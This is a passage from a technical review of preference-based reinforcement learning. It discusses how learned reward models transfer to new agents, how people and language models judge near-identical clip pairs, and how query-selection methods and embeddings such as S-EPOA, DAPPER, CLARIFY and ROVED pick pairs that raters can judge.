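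This does not necessarily contradict the QPA test, in which a mixture of queries lowered performance. The extra clips in that test came from the agent's past, while Zhu and colleagues add behaviour that the agent may soon adopt.

### A reward that suits one agent

All these systems continue to train on raters' earlier answers, so with on-policy queries the reward model learns about the range of behaviour the agent went through during training. Its scores for anything else are extrapolations that no rater has checked.

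Hu and colleagues think a learned reward can even help the agent by differing from the true reward. On the flat map, the learned reward penalised detours more strictly than the true reward did, which helped the agent find the direct route. In another test, the simulated teacher gave more answers and kept giving them until training ended. QPA then often learned faster than an agent that received the true reward, and on the Quadruped run task it also reached a higher score.

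Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar in their robot tasks, where agents trained on 1,400 simulated answers did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. They tentatively suggest that the learned reward also rewards behaviour that usually comes before high reward. This is plausible because each answer applies to a whole clip, so the steps leading up to a good moment get some of the credit for it. The agent then gets a useful signal earlier.

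But what usually follows an action depends on the agent. Leaning forward may come before a fast run in a skilled agent and before a fall in a beginner, so a reward for leaning forward helps only the skilled one. A reward can also stop helping the agent it was learned from as that agent improves. In the main QPA experiments, progress on some Quadruped tasks stalled after feedback ended, although the agent kept training.

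### Training a new agent on the same reward

Developers who only need the agent they have just trained can throw the reward model away. But they may want to reuse the reward model with a better learning algorithm, a different network or a changed environment. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether this works by freezing the learned reward, training a new agent on it from scratch, and measuring that agent's true return.

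One experiment in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of questions but kept the number of answers the same. The agent's total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. Ten reward functions were learned for each setting, and five new agents were trained on each function. Longer training improved the original agent but made the new agents worse.

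After 8 million steps, most of the judged clips showed high-reward behaviour, while the clips from the shorter runs covered poor, middling and good behaviour more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model therefore overfitted to good running and gave poor guidance to an agent that couldn't run yet.

This is only indirect evidence against on-policy queries. The experiments used randomly chosen pairs and varied the length of training, not the selection rule. They also used a simulated teacher, and longer training didn't clearly cause the same problem in small grid-like environments. A direct test would train new agents on frozen rewards from QPA and from PEBBLE, but the published QPA comparisons measure only the agent that trained alongside the reward model.

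A second experiment shows how a reward model can go wrong about places the agent doesn't visit. An agent was rewarded for staying in one of two rooms connected by a narrow doorway. It soon stayed in that room, so the reward model learned little about the other one and sometimes gave it high scores by accident. With a single reward network, some new agents did better than the original, but almost as many earned close to nothing. With the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original, because the accidental high scores mostly cancelled out. The original agent did about equally well in both cases, so testing it alone would not have revealed the problem. QPA uses a single reward model, which saves computation but loses the protection of averaging.

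Problems with reuse also appear outside these small tests. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* describes an experiment in which new agents trained on frozen reward models from successful runs. This did not work significantly better in any game than training the agent and the reward model together. McKinney and colleagues count some of the results as failures of the same general kind, but caution that the cause may be different in such complex tasks.

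A change in the environment can be just as damaging. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) fitted a reward function to an expert's behaviour in a small grid world, using the true reward of each step instead of preferences. The learned function differed from the true reward but still trained a good agent, even with a second goal block added. In another version of the world, however, it would have sent the agent to an object that destroys the goal, for a true return of zero.

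More recent work is somewhat more encouraging. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses preferences to correct a reward function that a person wrote. The corrected rewards mostly still worked when the researchers retrained agents from new random starting points. But in a blood glucose monitoring task, performance fell when they trained the agent for much longer than they had while learning the reward.

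## What happens when two segments are hard to tell apart?

Even when a pair of clips shows the agent's latest behaviour and the reward models disagree about it, the rater may be unable to tell which clip is better. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, the pairs chosen by ensemble disagreement often looked identical to people, so the researchers let raters skip hard pairs and mixed in more random ones.

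### Why uncertain pairs are often close

Suppose a robot has to learn how fast someone wants it to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second would rule out half of the range if they answered correctly, but nobody can see the difference between those two speeds.

*Asking Easy Questions* criticises volume removal for favouring questions whose two clips are hard to tell apart. Showing the same clip twice always gets the highest score the rule can give a two-clip question, 0.5. The rule works in practice only because the search for the best question tends to stop at some other one. In the paper's user studies, 15 people answered questions about two simulated tasks and 12 about a physical robot. They rated the questions chosen by information gain as easier than those chosen by volume removal,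 which included several pairs they couldn't tell apart.

Choosing queries by ensemble disagreement avoids pairs of identical segments, because every reward model gives both segments the same return and predicts a 50% chance that the first is preferred. But *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) proves that this method still favours segments of similar quality. Suppose three reward models estimate the difference between two segments' returns, and one is correct, one is 1 too low and one is 1 too high. If the true difference is 0, they predict 50%, 27% and 73%. If it is 4, they predict 98%, 95% and 99%. The errors are the same size in both cases, but the variance of the predictions is over a hundred times larger when the true difference is 0, because the logistic curve is steep around 50% and almost flat near 100%.

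The proof assumes that the models' errors are independent and equally large for every clip. Real errors are larger for unfamiliar behaviour, so selecting by disagreement can also pick a pair with a big difference in quality. Errors on two similar clips tend to cancel out. The rule should therefore favour clips that are about equally good but differ in the networks' inputs, perhaps in joint speeds that are hardly visible on video.

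### How often people can't decide

Mu and colleagues also tested how well people judge close pairs. The researchers themselves compared 1.5-second clips from four simulated tasks: a cheetah-like robot running, a two-legged robot running, a four-legged robot walking, and the same four-legged robot running. The two clips in a pair differed in return by 500, 100 or 10. As the difference shrank, the researchers' choices matched the true reward less often.

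The evidence is fairly rough. Mu and colleagues plot the match rates without stating them and don't say how many of them took part. They collected 60 answers for each difference, so a match rate of 70% would be uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. The tasks give at most 1 point per step, so two 50-step clips can't differ by 500 points. The differences presumably refer to the whole episodes the clips came from, so some mismatches may be correct judgements of clips that weren't typical of their episodes.

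In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) asked five people to compare 105 pairs of videos of a four-legged robot and say in which video the robot's body height and tilt were closer to those in a reference video. People could also answer "can't decide". The researchers calculated how far the robot in each video was from the reference, and used the difference between the two distances to measure how close the comparison was.

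On the closest pairs, people chose "can't decide" about 60% of the time. Once the difference exceeded 0.4, they always picked a robot. For example, a difference of 0.42 separates a robot that matches the reference from one that stands 16 cm too high and tilts by 4 degrees. When people did pick a robot, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difficulty. If they had been forced to choose and had guessed when undecided, their accuracy on the closest pairs could have fallen to just over 60%.

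Two segments can be hard to rank even when they look different. A robot that stands 8 cm too high is easy to tell from one that stands 8 cm too low, but both are equally far from the reference.

### What each answer does to the reward model

When a system trains on an answer, the correction to the predicted difference in return is proportional to the recorded weight minus the predicted probability. The table shows this correction when clip A is slightly better than clip B. A positive correction raises A's predicted return relative to B's.

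| Answer | Model predicts A with 50% | Model predicts A with 73% | Model predicts A with 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | +0.50 | +0.27 | +0.05 |
| B (wrong) | −0.50 | −0.73 | −0.95 |
| Tie | 0 | −0.23 | −0.45 |
| Skip | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rater's wrong answer harms the reward model most when the model had confidently predicted the right one. If the model predicts a clear winner but the rater sees none, recording a tie corrects the model, while skipping the query leaves its prediction unchanged.

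If a rater guesses, right and wrong answers are equally likely, so the average correction to the model is the same as for a tie. When the model predicts 73%, for example, the two possible corrections are +0.27 and −0.73, which average −0.23. But guesses are much noisier than ties. When the model predicts 50%, a tie changes nothing, while every guess pushes the model by 0.5 in a random direction. These pushes cancel out over many similar pairs, but a system with a few hundred answers may never collect that many.

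### Building pairs that people can judge

Mu and colleagues try to avoid close pairs by teaching the agent a repertoire of skills before anyone gives feedback. The agent receives a list of ten numbers, the skill code, and earns a reward for behaving differently when the code changes. Once it has learned to do so, the system takes the two clips in a pair from different skills and gives the pair the score

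$$(1+D)(1+V)$$

where D is the difference between the returns that the current reward model predicts for the two skills, and V is the ensemble disagreement. Both run from 0 to 1. A pair with maximum disagreement but no difference between the skills scores 1 × 2 = 2. A pair with D = 0.6 and V = 0.5 scores 1.6 × 1.5 = 2.4, so the system prefers it.

The main tests used a simulated teacher that answers at random when the returns of two episodes are too close. The threshold was 10%, 20% or 30% of the agent's recent average return. S-EPOA beat four other methods in most tasks, over five runs each. With the 30% threshold, the teacher could tell the clips apart in the following shares of pairs:

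| Task | Pairs picked by disagreement | Pairs picked by S-EPOA |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run | 33% | 48% |
| Walker run | 24% | 46% |
| Quadruped walk | 36% | 38% |
| Quadruped run | 25% | 29% |

More than half of S-EPOA's queries still got a random answer. The test also suits S-EPOA, because the method selects pairs whose predicted returns differ and the teacher counts a pair as hard when its true returns are close. Mu and colleagues judged some of the pairs themselves, giving 20 answers in each of three runs per method. Their answers matched the true reward more often on S-EPOA's pairs than on pairs selected by three other methods.

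Easier questions explain only part of S-EPOA's advantage. It also learned faster from a teacher that never made mistakes, and learning the skills first helped even when disagreement alone picked the pairs. S-EPOA's agent learns its skills for 500,000 to 1 million steps, while PEBBLE explored for only 9,000 steps in these tests, so S-EPOA starts with much more varied behaviour.

*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) looks for clips in which a robot arm visibly does something. When the arm hardly moves, the recorded positions of its gripper are close together, so the system measures their density and keeps the 30% of candidate pairs with the most movement. It then finds the main direction of movement in each clip and picks pairs with different directions. As published, this second step uses principal component analysis, which finds an axis but not which way the arm moved along it, so two identical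 movements can come out as opposites unless the code corrects for this.

In six simulated tasks, such as opening a window, adding SENIOR to PEBBLE raised the average success rate from 53% to 86%. Adding SENIOR to another method, MRN, raised the rate from 54% to 97%. Besides choosing pairs, SENIOR steers the agent towards places that raters favour but the agent rarely visits. Both helped, with the choice of pairs mattering most in the door-lock task and the exploration in the handle-press task.

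The simulated teacher in these tests reads the true reward, so it finds every pair equally easy to compare. SENIOR's success in these tests therefore can't come from choosing easier pairs. Perhaps the reward model learns more from clips with more movement. Ni and colleagues didn't measure whether people find SENIOR's pairs easier to compare. But they found that making 10% of the answers wrong sharply reduced performance, so choosing pairs that people judge more accurately could improve it a lot.

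DAPPER changes the agents as well as the choice of pairs. After every ten queries, it trains a new agent from scratch and compares it with earlier ones. A discriminator network learns from the "can't decide" answers to predict whether people can judge a pair. The new agent earns part of its reward for behaviour that should be easy to compare with that of earlier agents.

With a simulated rater who needed a difference of 0.4 to judge a pair, DAPPER learned the target posture, while a method that compared clips from a single agent had not learned it after 2,000 queries. Without the reward for pairs that are easy to judge, DAPPER needed more than three times as many queries. But the single-agent method also did worse when the rater could judge every pair, so using a variety of agents does more than make pairs easier to judge.

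Mu, Hu and colleagues take another approach in *CLARIFY*. They learn an embedding, which represents each segment as a list of numbers and separates segments of clearly different quality.

### Asking which pair is easier

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Comparisons*, instead change the question they ask the rater. In their distinguishability query, the rater sees two pairs of clips, says which pair is easier to tell apart, and then picks the better clip in that pair only. The system still learns something about the harder pair, which is that its clips presumably differ less in value.

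How easily a rater can tell two segments apart shows how strong the preference is, which an ordinary comparison doesn't. The agent in the earlier example has to choose between a safe 0 and an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. Ordinary comparisons by a perfect rater couldn't show whether the prize was worth the risk. But suppose a rater compares winning with safety, and safety with losing. The gap in value is the size of the prize in the first pair and 10 in the second. If the rater finds the first pair easier to tell apart, the prize must be worth more than 10, so the agent should gamble.

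*Comparing Comparisons* reports that its method learned faster and produced easier questions than earlier methods in tests on robot movement and manipulation. The method looks most promising in classic control problems where the strength of a preference matters.

However, the rater has to watch four clips to give one preference. There are also only four possible answers (two pairs, with two clips in each), so a query can provide at most 2 bits of information, the same maximum as separate answers about both pairs. The benefit has to come from the kind of information and from fewer mistakes. Choosing the easier pair can also be hard when the gaps are similar, such as 9 and 10. And people may find a pair easy because the difference is obvious on screen, even if they hardly care about it.

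A system could also estimate the strength of a preference from how quickly a rater answers or how much several raters agree, but Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues warn in *ResponseRank* that other factors influence both signals.

### A language model with the same difficulty

In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) replaced the simulated teacher with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model was given the positions of a robot arm and its target as text and picked the better of two trajectories. On a button-pressing task, its choices matched the true reward only 58.2% of the time, and the agent never learned the task.

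Many of the pairs came from an agent that couldn't yet do anything useful. In one pair, the arm drifts upwards in one trajectory and back to the left in the other, and neither reaches the button. A simulated teacher can always pick a winner by adding up the rewards, but a person or a language model has little basis for choosing.

Their system, RL-SaLLM-F, makes two changes:

1. It asks about each pair twice, with the trajectories in opposite order, and discards the pair if the answers conflict. This raised the match rate to 64.8%.
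2. It asks the language model to write an improved version of the trajectory it preferred, and records the new version as the winner of an additional pair. The imagined movement doesn't have to be physically possible. With these pairs as well, the match rate on real ones rose to 72.3%, probably because the agent improved and produced clips that were easier to judge.

In four tasks, the system discarded 34% to 38% of the pairs. A judge that answered at random would contradict itself on half the pairs. In a test on opening a drawer, the larger model, GPT-4o, matched the true reward more often and declared more ties. Both models are old, so these rates are weak evidence of how well current models would judge.

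### Recorded ties and lost answers

These results seem to conflict with *B-Pref*, where picking uncertain pairs produced the best agents even though the Equal teacher declared more ties. How each study handles close pairs could explain part of the difference. The Equal teacher declares a tie only when the returns are close, and the reward model trains on that tie. In the S-EPOA tests, a close pair gets a random answer. When people skip a pair, as in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, the reward model learns nothing from it, and in DAPPER a tie trains only the discriminator.

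Skipping a pair can also waste the next question. The reward models still disagree about the pair, so a system that picks pairs by disagreement may soon choose a similar one.

*Asking Easy Questions* tested this with 100 simulated reward functions. The simulated users could answer "about equal", which they did 46% of the time when two clips had the same reward and 10% when the rewards differed by 3. Using these answers instead of discarding them improved learning in three of the four tasks and made little difference in the other. However, the learning program used the exact formula that determined when the simulated users called two clips equal, and nobody has such a formula for a real person.

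Tu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They tried recording a tie whenever the language model gave contradictory answers about a pair, but discarding the pair worked better. The two results are compatible because the ties mean different things. The simulated users label a pair "about equal" mostly when the rewards are close. The language model gives contradictory answers when it can't reliably compare the pair, and one trajectory may still be much better. In that case, recording a tie trains the reward model to rate the two as equally good.

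The 2017 system gave raters a separate answer for each of these two cases, but DAPPER combines them into one answer. That is a reason not to train the reward model on it.

The treatment of ties can't fully explain these results, because S-EPOA also beat the other methods with a perfect teacher. The *B-Pref* comparison of selection rules covered only one simulated robot. None of these studies gave people the same close pairs and varied only whether ties counted.

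### What easy pairs leave out

Avoiding every close pair creates a different problem, because the reward model can then rank similar segments in the wrong order. Suppose an agent can fall, jog or run, with true returns of 0, 5 and 6, and raters compare only falling with jogging and falling with running. A reward model with the correct returns predicts that raters will prefer jogging and running to falling, each with a probability above 99%. A model that gives jogging 6 and running 5 predicts the same two probabilities, but swapped between the pairs. If raters prefer jogging and running to falling every time, both models have exactly the same loss, and an agent trained on the wrong one will jog instead of run.

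Only a comparison of jogging with running can settle this. The true returns imply a 73% chance that a rater will choose running, so a single answer isn't reliable. But each vote for running makes the correct model 2.7 times more likely relative to the wrong one, and each vote for jogging reduces that ratio by the same factor, so a modest number of answers is usually enough. Close comparisons like this matter more as the agent improves, because it stops falling and the remaining choices are between good and slightly better behaviour.

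RL-SaLLM-F provides some evidence of this risk. When Tu and colleagues trained the reward model only on pairs with an imagined winner, the agent often improved quickly and then became unstable. In one recording of an arm that pressed a button and then moved away, the learned reward had a peak that the true reward lacked. The missing close comparisons are only one possible cause, since errors in the imagined trajectories may also have contributed.

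## How is similarity between segments measured, and what do embeddings show?

A system that avoids close pairs, or keeps near-copies out of a batch, needs to measure how alike two segments are. The coverage rules in *B-Pref* used the straight-line distance between raw states, and DUO compared predicted rewards. Other systems turn each segment into an embedding, a short list of numbers, and measure distances between embeddings. Two segments that are close under one of these measures can be far apart under another.

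### Three ways past a laptop

*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a small grid world in which a robot carries a cup past a laptop. Suppose the grid is 5 by 5 squares, the laptop is in the middle, and the robot moves from the bottom left corner to the top right. Each clip then consists of 19 numbers: the two coordinates of each of nine positions, and the angle of the cup at the end.

In clip A, the robot goes up and then right with the cup upright. In clip B, it goes right and then up, also with the cup upright. In clip C, it takes the same route as in A but ends with the cup on its side.

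| Pair | Distance between raw states | Difference that matters to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9.4 | None, since both keep the same distance from the laptop and spill nothing |
| A and C | 1.6 | C spills the coffee |

Someone who cares only about the laptop and the coffee would give A and B the same reward and C a much lower one, but by raw distance A is far closer to C than to B. Raw distance also depends on the choice of units. The table measures the angle in radians. If it used degrees, the distance between A and C would be 90, and A would be closer to B than to C.

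A designer can choose by hand which features of the segments to compare, as Ni and colleagues do with the direction of a gripper's movement. This works only if the designer knows in advance what raters care about.

### What an autoencoder keeps

An autoencoder learns an embedding without raters' answers, by compressing each segment into a few numbers and trying to rebuild the segment from them. *Improving Sample-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Holk, 2025) describes picking segments from different clusters in such an embedding to vary the queries. The method, published in 2023 as VARIQuery, also takes the reward model into account. *Towards safe, aligned, and efficient reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Marta, 2025) describes an active learning method of this kind, which combines unsupervised learning with uncertainty estimates.

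An autoencoder keeps the information that most reduces its error in rebuilding the input. In the laptop example, confusing the two routes causes a squared error of 88, while missing that the cup is on its side causes one of only about 2.5. An autoencoder with too little capacity for both will store the route and lose the cup's orientation. The clusters would then be groups of routes, and varied queries would mostly compare segments that differ in ways the owner doesn't care about.

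The same weakness affects another use of the embedding. Holk creates extra training pairs by interpolating between the segments of a judged pair. This assumes that a rater who prefers one segment to another would still prefer it if the two were slightly more alike. The assumption is reasonable for small changes, but not if the embedding has lost the detail that decided the rater's choice.

Bobu and colleagues tested an autoencoder as a basis for learning rewards from simulated preferences. It did about as well as most other baselines in the grid world. It did much worse with a simulated robot arm, where each trajectory consists of 2,037 numbers. They didn't use the autoencoder to pick queries, so this is only indirect evidence about VARIQuery.

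### Asking people which clips are alike

SIRL gets its distances from people. A person watches three trajectories and picks the two that are most similar. The system then trains an embedding in which those two are close together and the third is further away. For two similar trajectories A and P and an odd one out N, the loss is

$$\max\big(d(A,P)-d(A,N)+\alpha,\;0\big)$$

where d is the squared distance between embeddings. The loss is 0 once N is further from A than P is by at least the margin α. The full loss adds the same term with A and P swapped.

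A person who sees the three laptop clips would presumably pick A and B as the most similar, so training moves their embeddings closer together despite their different routes. In a test on the grid world, the learned embedding matched a clip in which the robot stayed far from the laptop and held the cup on its side with clips that shared both features but had quite different states. For another clip, it treated a nearby route as very different because the robot held the cup upright and kept away from the laptop.

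To measure how much an embedding captures, Bobu and colleagues froze it and trained a linear layer to predict the features that the simulated person cared about, such as the distance from the laptop. On new trajectories, SIRL's embedding gave better predictions than the autoencoder's or one learned from preferences. But with the robot arm, reward models built on SIRL's embedding gained nothing from 100 similarity answers and beat all the alternatives only with more answers, most clearly with 1,000.

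An untrained, random embedding often worked better than one learned from other people's preferences. The researchers suspect that an embedding trained on preferences captures coincidences in the data, which make it harder for the robot to learn what a new person wants.

In a user study, ten participants each answered 100 similarity queries and then 100 preference queries. The embedding trained on their similarity answers predicted the true features about twice as well as a random embedding. It also improved predictions of people's preferences, including those of a person whose similarity answers weren't used in training. The improvement was statistically significant but much smaller than in simulation.

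The researchers made the task easier by telling participants which two features mattered, but some still found it hard to weigh one against the other. Suppose a fourth clip, D, keeps the cup upright but passes closer to the laptop than A does. Whether A is more like C or D depends on how much someone cares about spilled coffee compared with the laptop, so a similarity judgement may contain a preference. Some participants also changed their judgement when they looked at the trajectories from another angle.

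The preference queries in these experiments were random or preset. SIRL therefore shows that people can teach a system a useful measure of similarity, but not that the measure helps the system choose better queries.

### CLARIFY's two losses

CLARIFY, which Mu and colleagues published in 2025, learns distances between segments from the preference answers and uses those distances to pick queries. It works with a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour. Raters can skip a pair when they see no clear winner, and the system learns from the skips as well as the choices. An encoder network turns each segment into an embedding z of 16 numbers.

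The first part of its training objective, the ambiguity loss, is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{amb}}=-\,\mathbb E_{\text{clear}}\lVert z_0-z_1\rVert+\mathbb E_{\text{skipped}}\lVert z_0-z_1\rVert$$

Lowering the loss moves the two segments of a clear pair apart and the two segments of a skipped pair closer together. With few answers, the encoder can overfit or map ambiguous segments to a single point. The loss also doesn't depend on which segment was preferred.

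The quadrilateral loss adds that information. It takes two clear queries at a time, one with winner z₊ and loser z₋, the other with winner z′₊ and loser z′₋:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{quad}}=\mathbb E\Big[\lVert z_+-z'_+\rVert+\lVert z_--z'_-\rVert-\lVert z_+-z'_-\rVert-\lVert z'_+-z_-\rVert\Big]$$

This loss is low when two queries' winners are close together, their losers are close together, and each winner is far from the other query's loser. Suppose the embeddings are positions on a line. The first query has its winner at 0.9 and its loser at 0.1, and the second has its winner at 0.3 and its loser at 0.2. The loss is 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.7 − 0.2 = −0.2. If the second winner moves from 0.3 to 0.8, the loss falls to −1.2.

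Combining queries also produces many training examples from a small dataset, since 1,000 clear answers give almost 500,000 pairs of queries. Some of these pairs mislead the encoder, because the winner of one query may be a worse segment than the loser of another, yet the training loss still pulls the two winners together. This should average out over many random queries, since segments with high returns win more often than they lose.

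Mu and colleagues checked this with 1,000 points, each with a value between 0 and 1 and a random starting position on a plane. Training on the quadrilateral loss arranged the points in a smooth gradient from high to low values.

The objective has two more terms. One makes the embeddings useful for reconstructing the agent's actions, and the other keeps them from growing without limit.

The paper also includes a proof that minimising the ambiguity loss puts every clear pair further apart than every skipped pair, with a fixed margin between them. The proof has a gap, because its main step moves a clear pair apart and a skipped pair together. This lowers the loss whatever their distances were before, so it can't establish which pair ends up further apart. A fixed margin also can't exist in general when a rater skips every pair below some difference in return. A pair just above that limit and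 a pair just below it can be almost identical, and then their embedding distances will be almost identical too.

### Picking queries by distance

CLARIFY divides embedding distances into ranges and calculates the share c of earlier queries in each range that had a clear answer. It then gives each range the weight

$$w=\frac12\left(\frac{\max(0,\,2c-1)}{\sum\max(0,\,2c-1)}+\frac{c/(1-c)}{\sum c/(1-c)}\right)$$

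where the sums run over all the ranges. The first part ignores distances at which most pairs were unclear, and the second still gives them a small chance. The system keeps or rejects random candidates so that their distances follow the original distribution multiplied by these weights, a procedure called rejection sampling. The table shows an example with three ranges.

| Embedding distance | Clear answers so far | Share of candidates before | Weight | Share of candidates after |
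|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40% | 50% | 0.05 | 11% |
| Medium | 60% | 30% | 0.25 | 31% |
| Long | 80% | 20% | 0.70 | 58% |

In this example, the expected share of clear answers rises from 54% to 69%. CLARIFY picks the remaining candidate pairs on which its reward models disagree most. Every 50 queries, it updates the encoder and the reward model with the new answers.

In the main tests, a simulated teacher skipped a pair of segments when their returns differed by less than half the average segment return. The next table shows how often the teacher gave a clear answer. The disagreement method comes from *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, and the baseline is an ordinary reward network without a disagreement rule.

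| Task | CLARIFY | Disagreement | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial-turn | 76% | 32% | 47% |
| Hammer | 63% | 13% | 50% |
| Sweep-into | 69% | 26% | 37% |
| Walker-walk | 47% | 16% | 36% |

Disagreement sampling picked fewer clear pairs than the baseline in all four tasks, as expected if it favours segments of similar quality. CLARIFY's agents had the highest average score of six methods in all nine tasks that Mu and colleagues tested. With a teacher that skipped more pairs, they came first in eight. Each average covers six runs, and the lead was small in some tasks. When the robot had to insert a peg, for example, CLARIFY's agents succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 22% for agents trained with disagreement sampling.

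A higher share of usable answers probably explains only part of the gain. On dial-turn, CLARIFY's agents reached a success rate of 60% with 100 queries, half of them chosen at random, while a comparison method reached 59% with 2,000. (The paper calls this method the baseline, but its scores at 1,000 queries match those reported elsewhere for disagreement sampling.) Even if only 32% of its answers were clear, the comparison method would get over 600 usable ones from 2,000 queries. Perhaps CLARIFY's pairs also cover a wider range of good and bad behaviour.

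The embedding must include information from the answers to be useful. On sweep-into, agents succeeded 68% of the time with both losses, 62% with only the quadrilateral loss and 53% with only the ambiguity loss. With neither, the encoder learned mainly from reconstructing actions, and the rate fell to 40%, below the 61% from disagreement sampling, which uses no embedding.

### The test with human raters

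Mu and colleagues then judged pairs from walker-walk themselves. They gave 100 answers in each of three runs per method, with these average results:

| | CLARIFY | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's return | 421 | 266 |
| Pairs with a clear answer | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that matched the true reward | 87% | 67% |

If the 100 answers include skips, a run with CLARIFY gave the reward model about 55 right answers and 8 wrong ones, while a run with disagreement sampling gave it about 36 right and 18 wrong. The difference in accuracy therefore mattered more than the difference in the number of clear answers. The simulated tests don't show this effect because their teacher never picks the wrong segment.

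The difference in return is large compared with the variation between runs, but there were only three runs. The raters were also the method's designers, and the paper doesn't mention hiding from them which method had picked a pair. They followed written instructions that mirrored the true reward, preferring first the robot that stood more stably, then the one that moved faster or more smoothly, then the one with the better posture. People who form their own idea of good walking might agree less with the true reward on any pair.

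### Why the clearest pairs are not the best

Although clear answers are valuable, choosing only the distances at which pairs are most often clear worked worse than CLARIFY's usual sampling. Agents succeeded 61% of the time rather than 78% on dial-turn, and 49% rather than 68% on sweep-into, where this selection also did worse than disagreement sampling. Mu and colleagues suspect that the queries were too similar to one another, though they didn't measure this. The selection would also leave out close comparisons, such as jogging with running in the earlier example.

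Long distances don't always make a question easy, either. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, assume that a person has an ideal point in the embedding space and tends to prefer the option closer to it. They also assume that people judge an option less precisely the further it is from their ideal. The probability of choosing p over q is then

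$$P(p\succ q)=\Phi\left(\frac{d_q^2-d_p^2}{\sigma_0\sqrt{d_q^4+d_p^4}}\right)$$

where d_p and d_q are the distances of the two options from the ideal, σ₀ sets the amount of noise, and Φ is the logistic function.

Suppose someone's ideal room temperature is 21°C, the system's best guess is 20°C, and σ₀ is 0.5. If the choice is between rooms at 19.9°C and 20.1°C, the person picks the warmer one with 63% probability. The probability rises to 88% for 19°C and 21°C, but falls back to 63% for 10°C and 30°C, because one room is far too cold and the other far too hot. Nadagouda and colleagues therefore look for pairs that are a moderate distance apart.

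This differs from CLARIFY, where longer distances usually mean clearer answers because the embedding is trained so that distant segments differ in quality. Other distances may only measure a difference in kind. For example, temperatures of 10°C and 30°C are far apart but almost equally bad. A designer therefore has to know whether a distance measures quality before using it to find easy questions.

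### Reading the t-SNE plots

Mu and colleagues also present plots of CLARIFY's embeddings as evidence that the embedding space is meaningful. The plots use t-SNE, a method for showing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Each point is a segment, coloured by its return. In most tasks, segments with high and low returns form separate clusters, with a smooth transition between them.

Such clusters are expected, because the simulated teacher bases its answers on returns, the losses arrange the embeddings to fit those answers, and the colours in the plot also show returns. A plot of segments that the encoder had not seen in training would at least test whether the arrangement extends to new behaviour, but the paper doesn't state whether the plotted segments were held out.

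The gaps between clusters are also hard to interpret, because of how t-SNE works. For every point i, it converts distances into the probability of picking each other point j as a neighbour:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

It sets σᵢ separately for each point so that all points have about the same effective number of neighbours. It then arranges the points on the page so that a similar calculation using their new positions gives similar probabilities.

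Suppose the squared distance is 1 between points in the same group and 9 between points in different groups. Adding 100 to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so the probabilities and the plot stay the same. But points in other groups go from being three times as far away as points in the same group to being only 4% further away (10.44 compared with 10.05).

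*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that any plot with well-separated clusters could come from data with strong clusters or from data with arbitrarily weak ones. Conversely, *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) gives examples of data with clear clusters that t-SNE fails to show. A better score on t-SNE's objective can also go with a worse plot.

The most extreme t-SNE distortions occur only with many more dimensions than CLARIFY's 16, but the size of a gap in the plot still doesn't measure how far apart good and bad segments are in the embedding. The smooth change in colour is better evidence. It suggests that nearby segments have similar returns, because t-SNE is designed to keep neighbours together. The clear-query rates are more convincing than either the gap or the colours, because CLARIFY chose the pairs before the teacher judged them.

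An encoder trained without preference labels avoids some of this circularity. *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) includes a t-SNE plot in which expert and worse behaviour form separate clusters, although the encoder was trained without labels distinguishing them. But the clusters could reflect differences other than quality, such as experts moving faster or visiting different places.

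CLARIFY's embedding plots also contain no information about its reward model, which is a separate network. The embedding only helps choose the queries, so the reward model could learn something quite wrong from the answers and the plots would look the same.

### Matching video frames to a description

A vision-language embedding model places images and text in the same space. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses one to measure how well each frame of a segment matches a description of the task, such as "open the door". Summing over the frames gives each segment a score, and the segment with the higher score is preferred. Unlike the distance between two segments, these scores can show which one is better.

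The scores are too rough to use alone. Agents trained only on the embeddings had no meaningful success in simulated robot-arm tasks. The system, ROVED, therefore compares the embedding's answer for each pair with its reward model's prediction:

1. If the two agree well enough, it keeps the embedding's answer.
2. If the reward model gives that answer a probability below about 1 in 1,000, it reverses the answer.
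3. The pairs in between are uncertain, and it sends some of them to an oracle, which can be a person or a larger AI model. These make up at most a quarter of each batch.

The oracle's answers train the reward model and adjust the embedding to the task. Reversing answers is risky because a confidently wrong reward model will override correct answers from the embedding.

In most of the eight tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with half as many oracle answers, and in drawer-open it needed a fifth as many. An embedding adjusted on one task also helped with a related one, where 2,500 oracle answers were enough to match what PEBBLE achieved with 25,000. The oracle in the main tests was evidently a program, given such large budgets and five runs per task. Ghosh and colleagues also used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, as the oracle in a few tasks, and ROVED again needed half as many answers as a method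 that asked the model about every pair.

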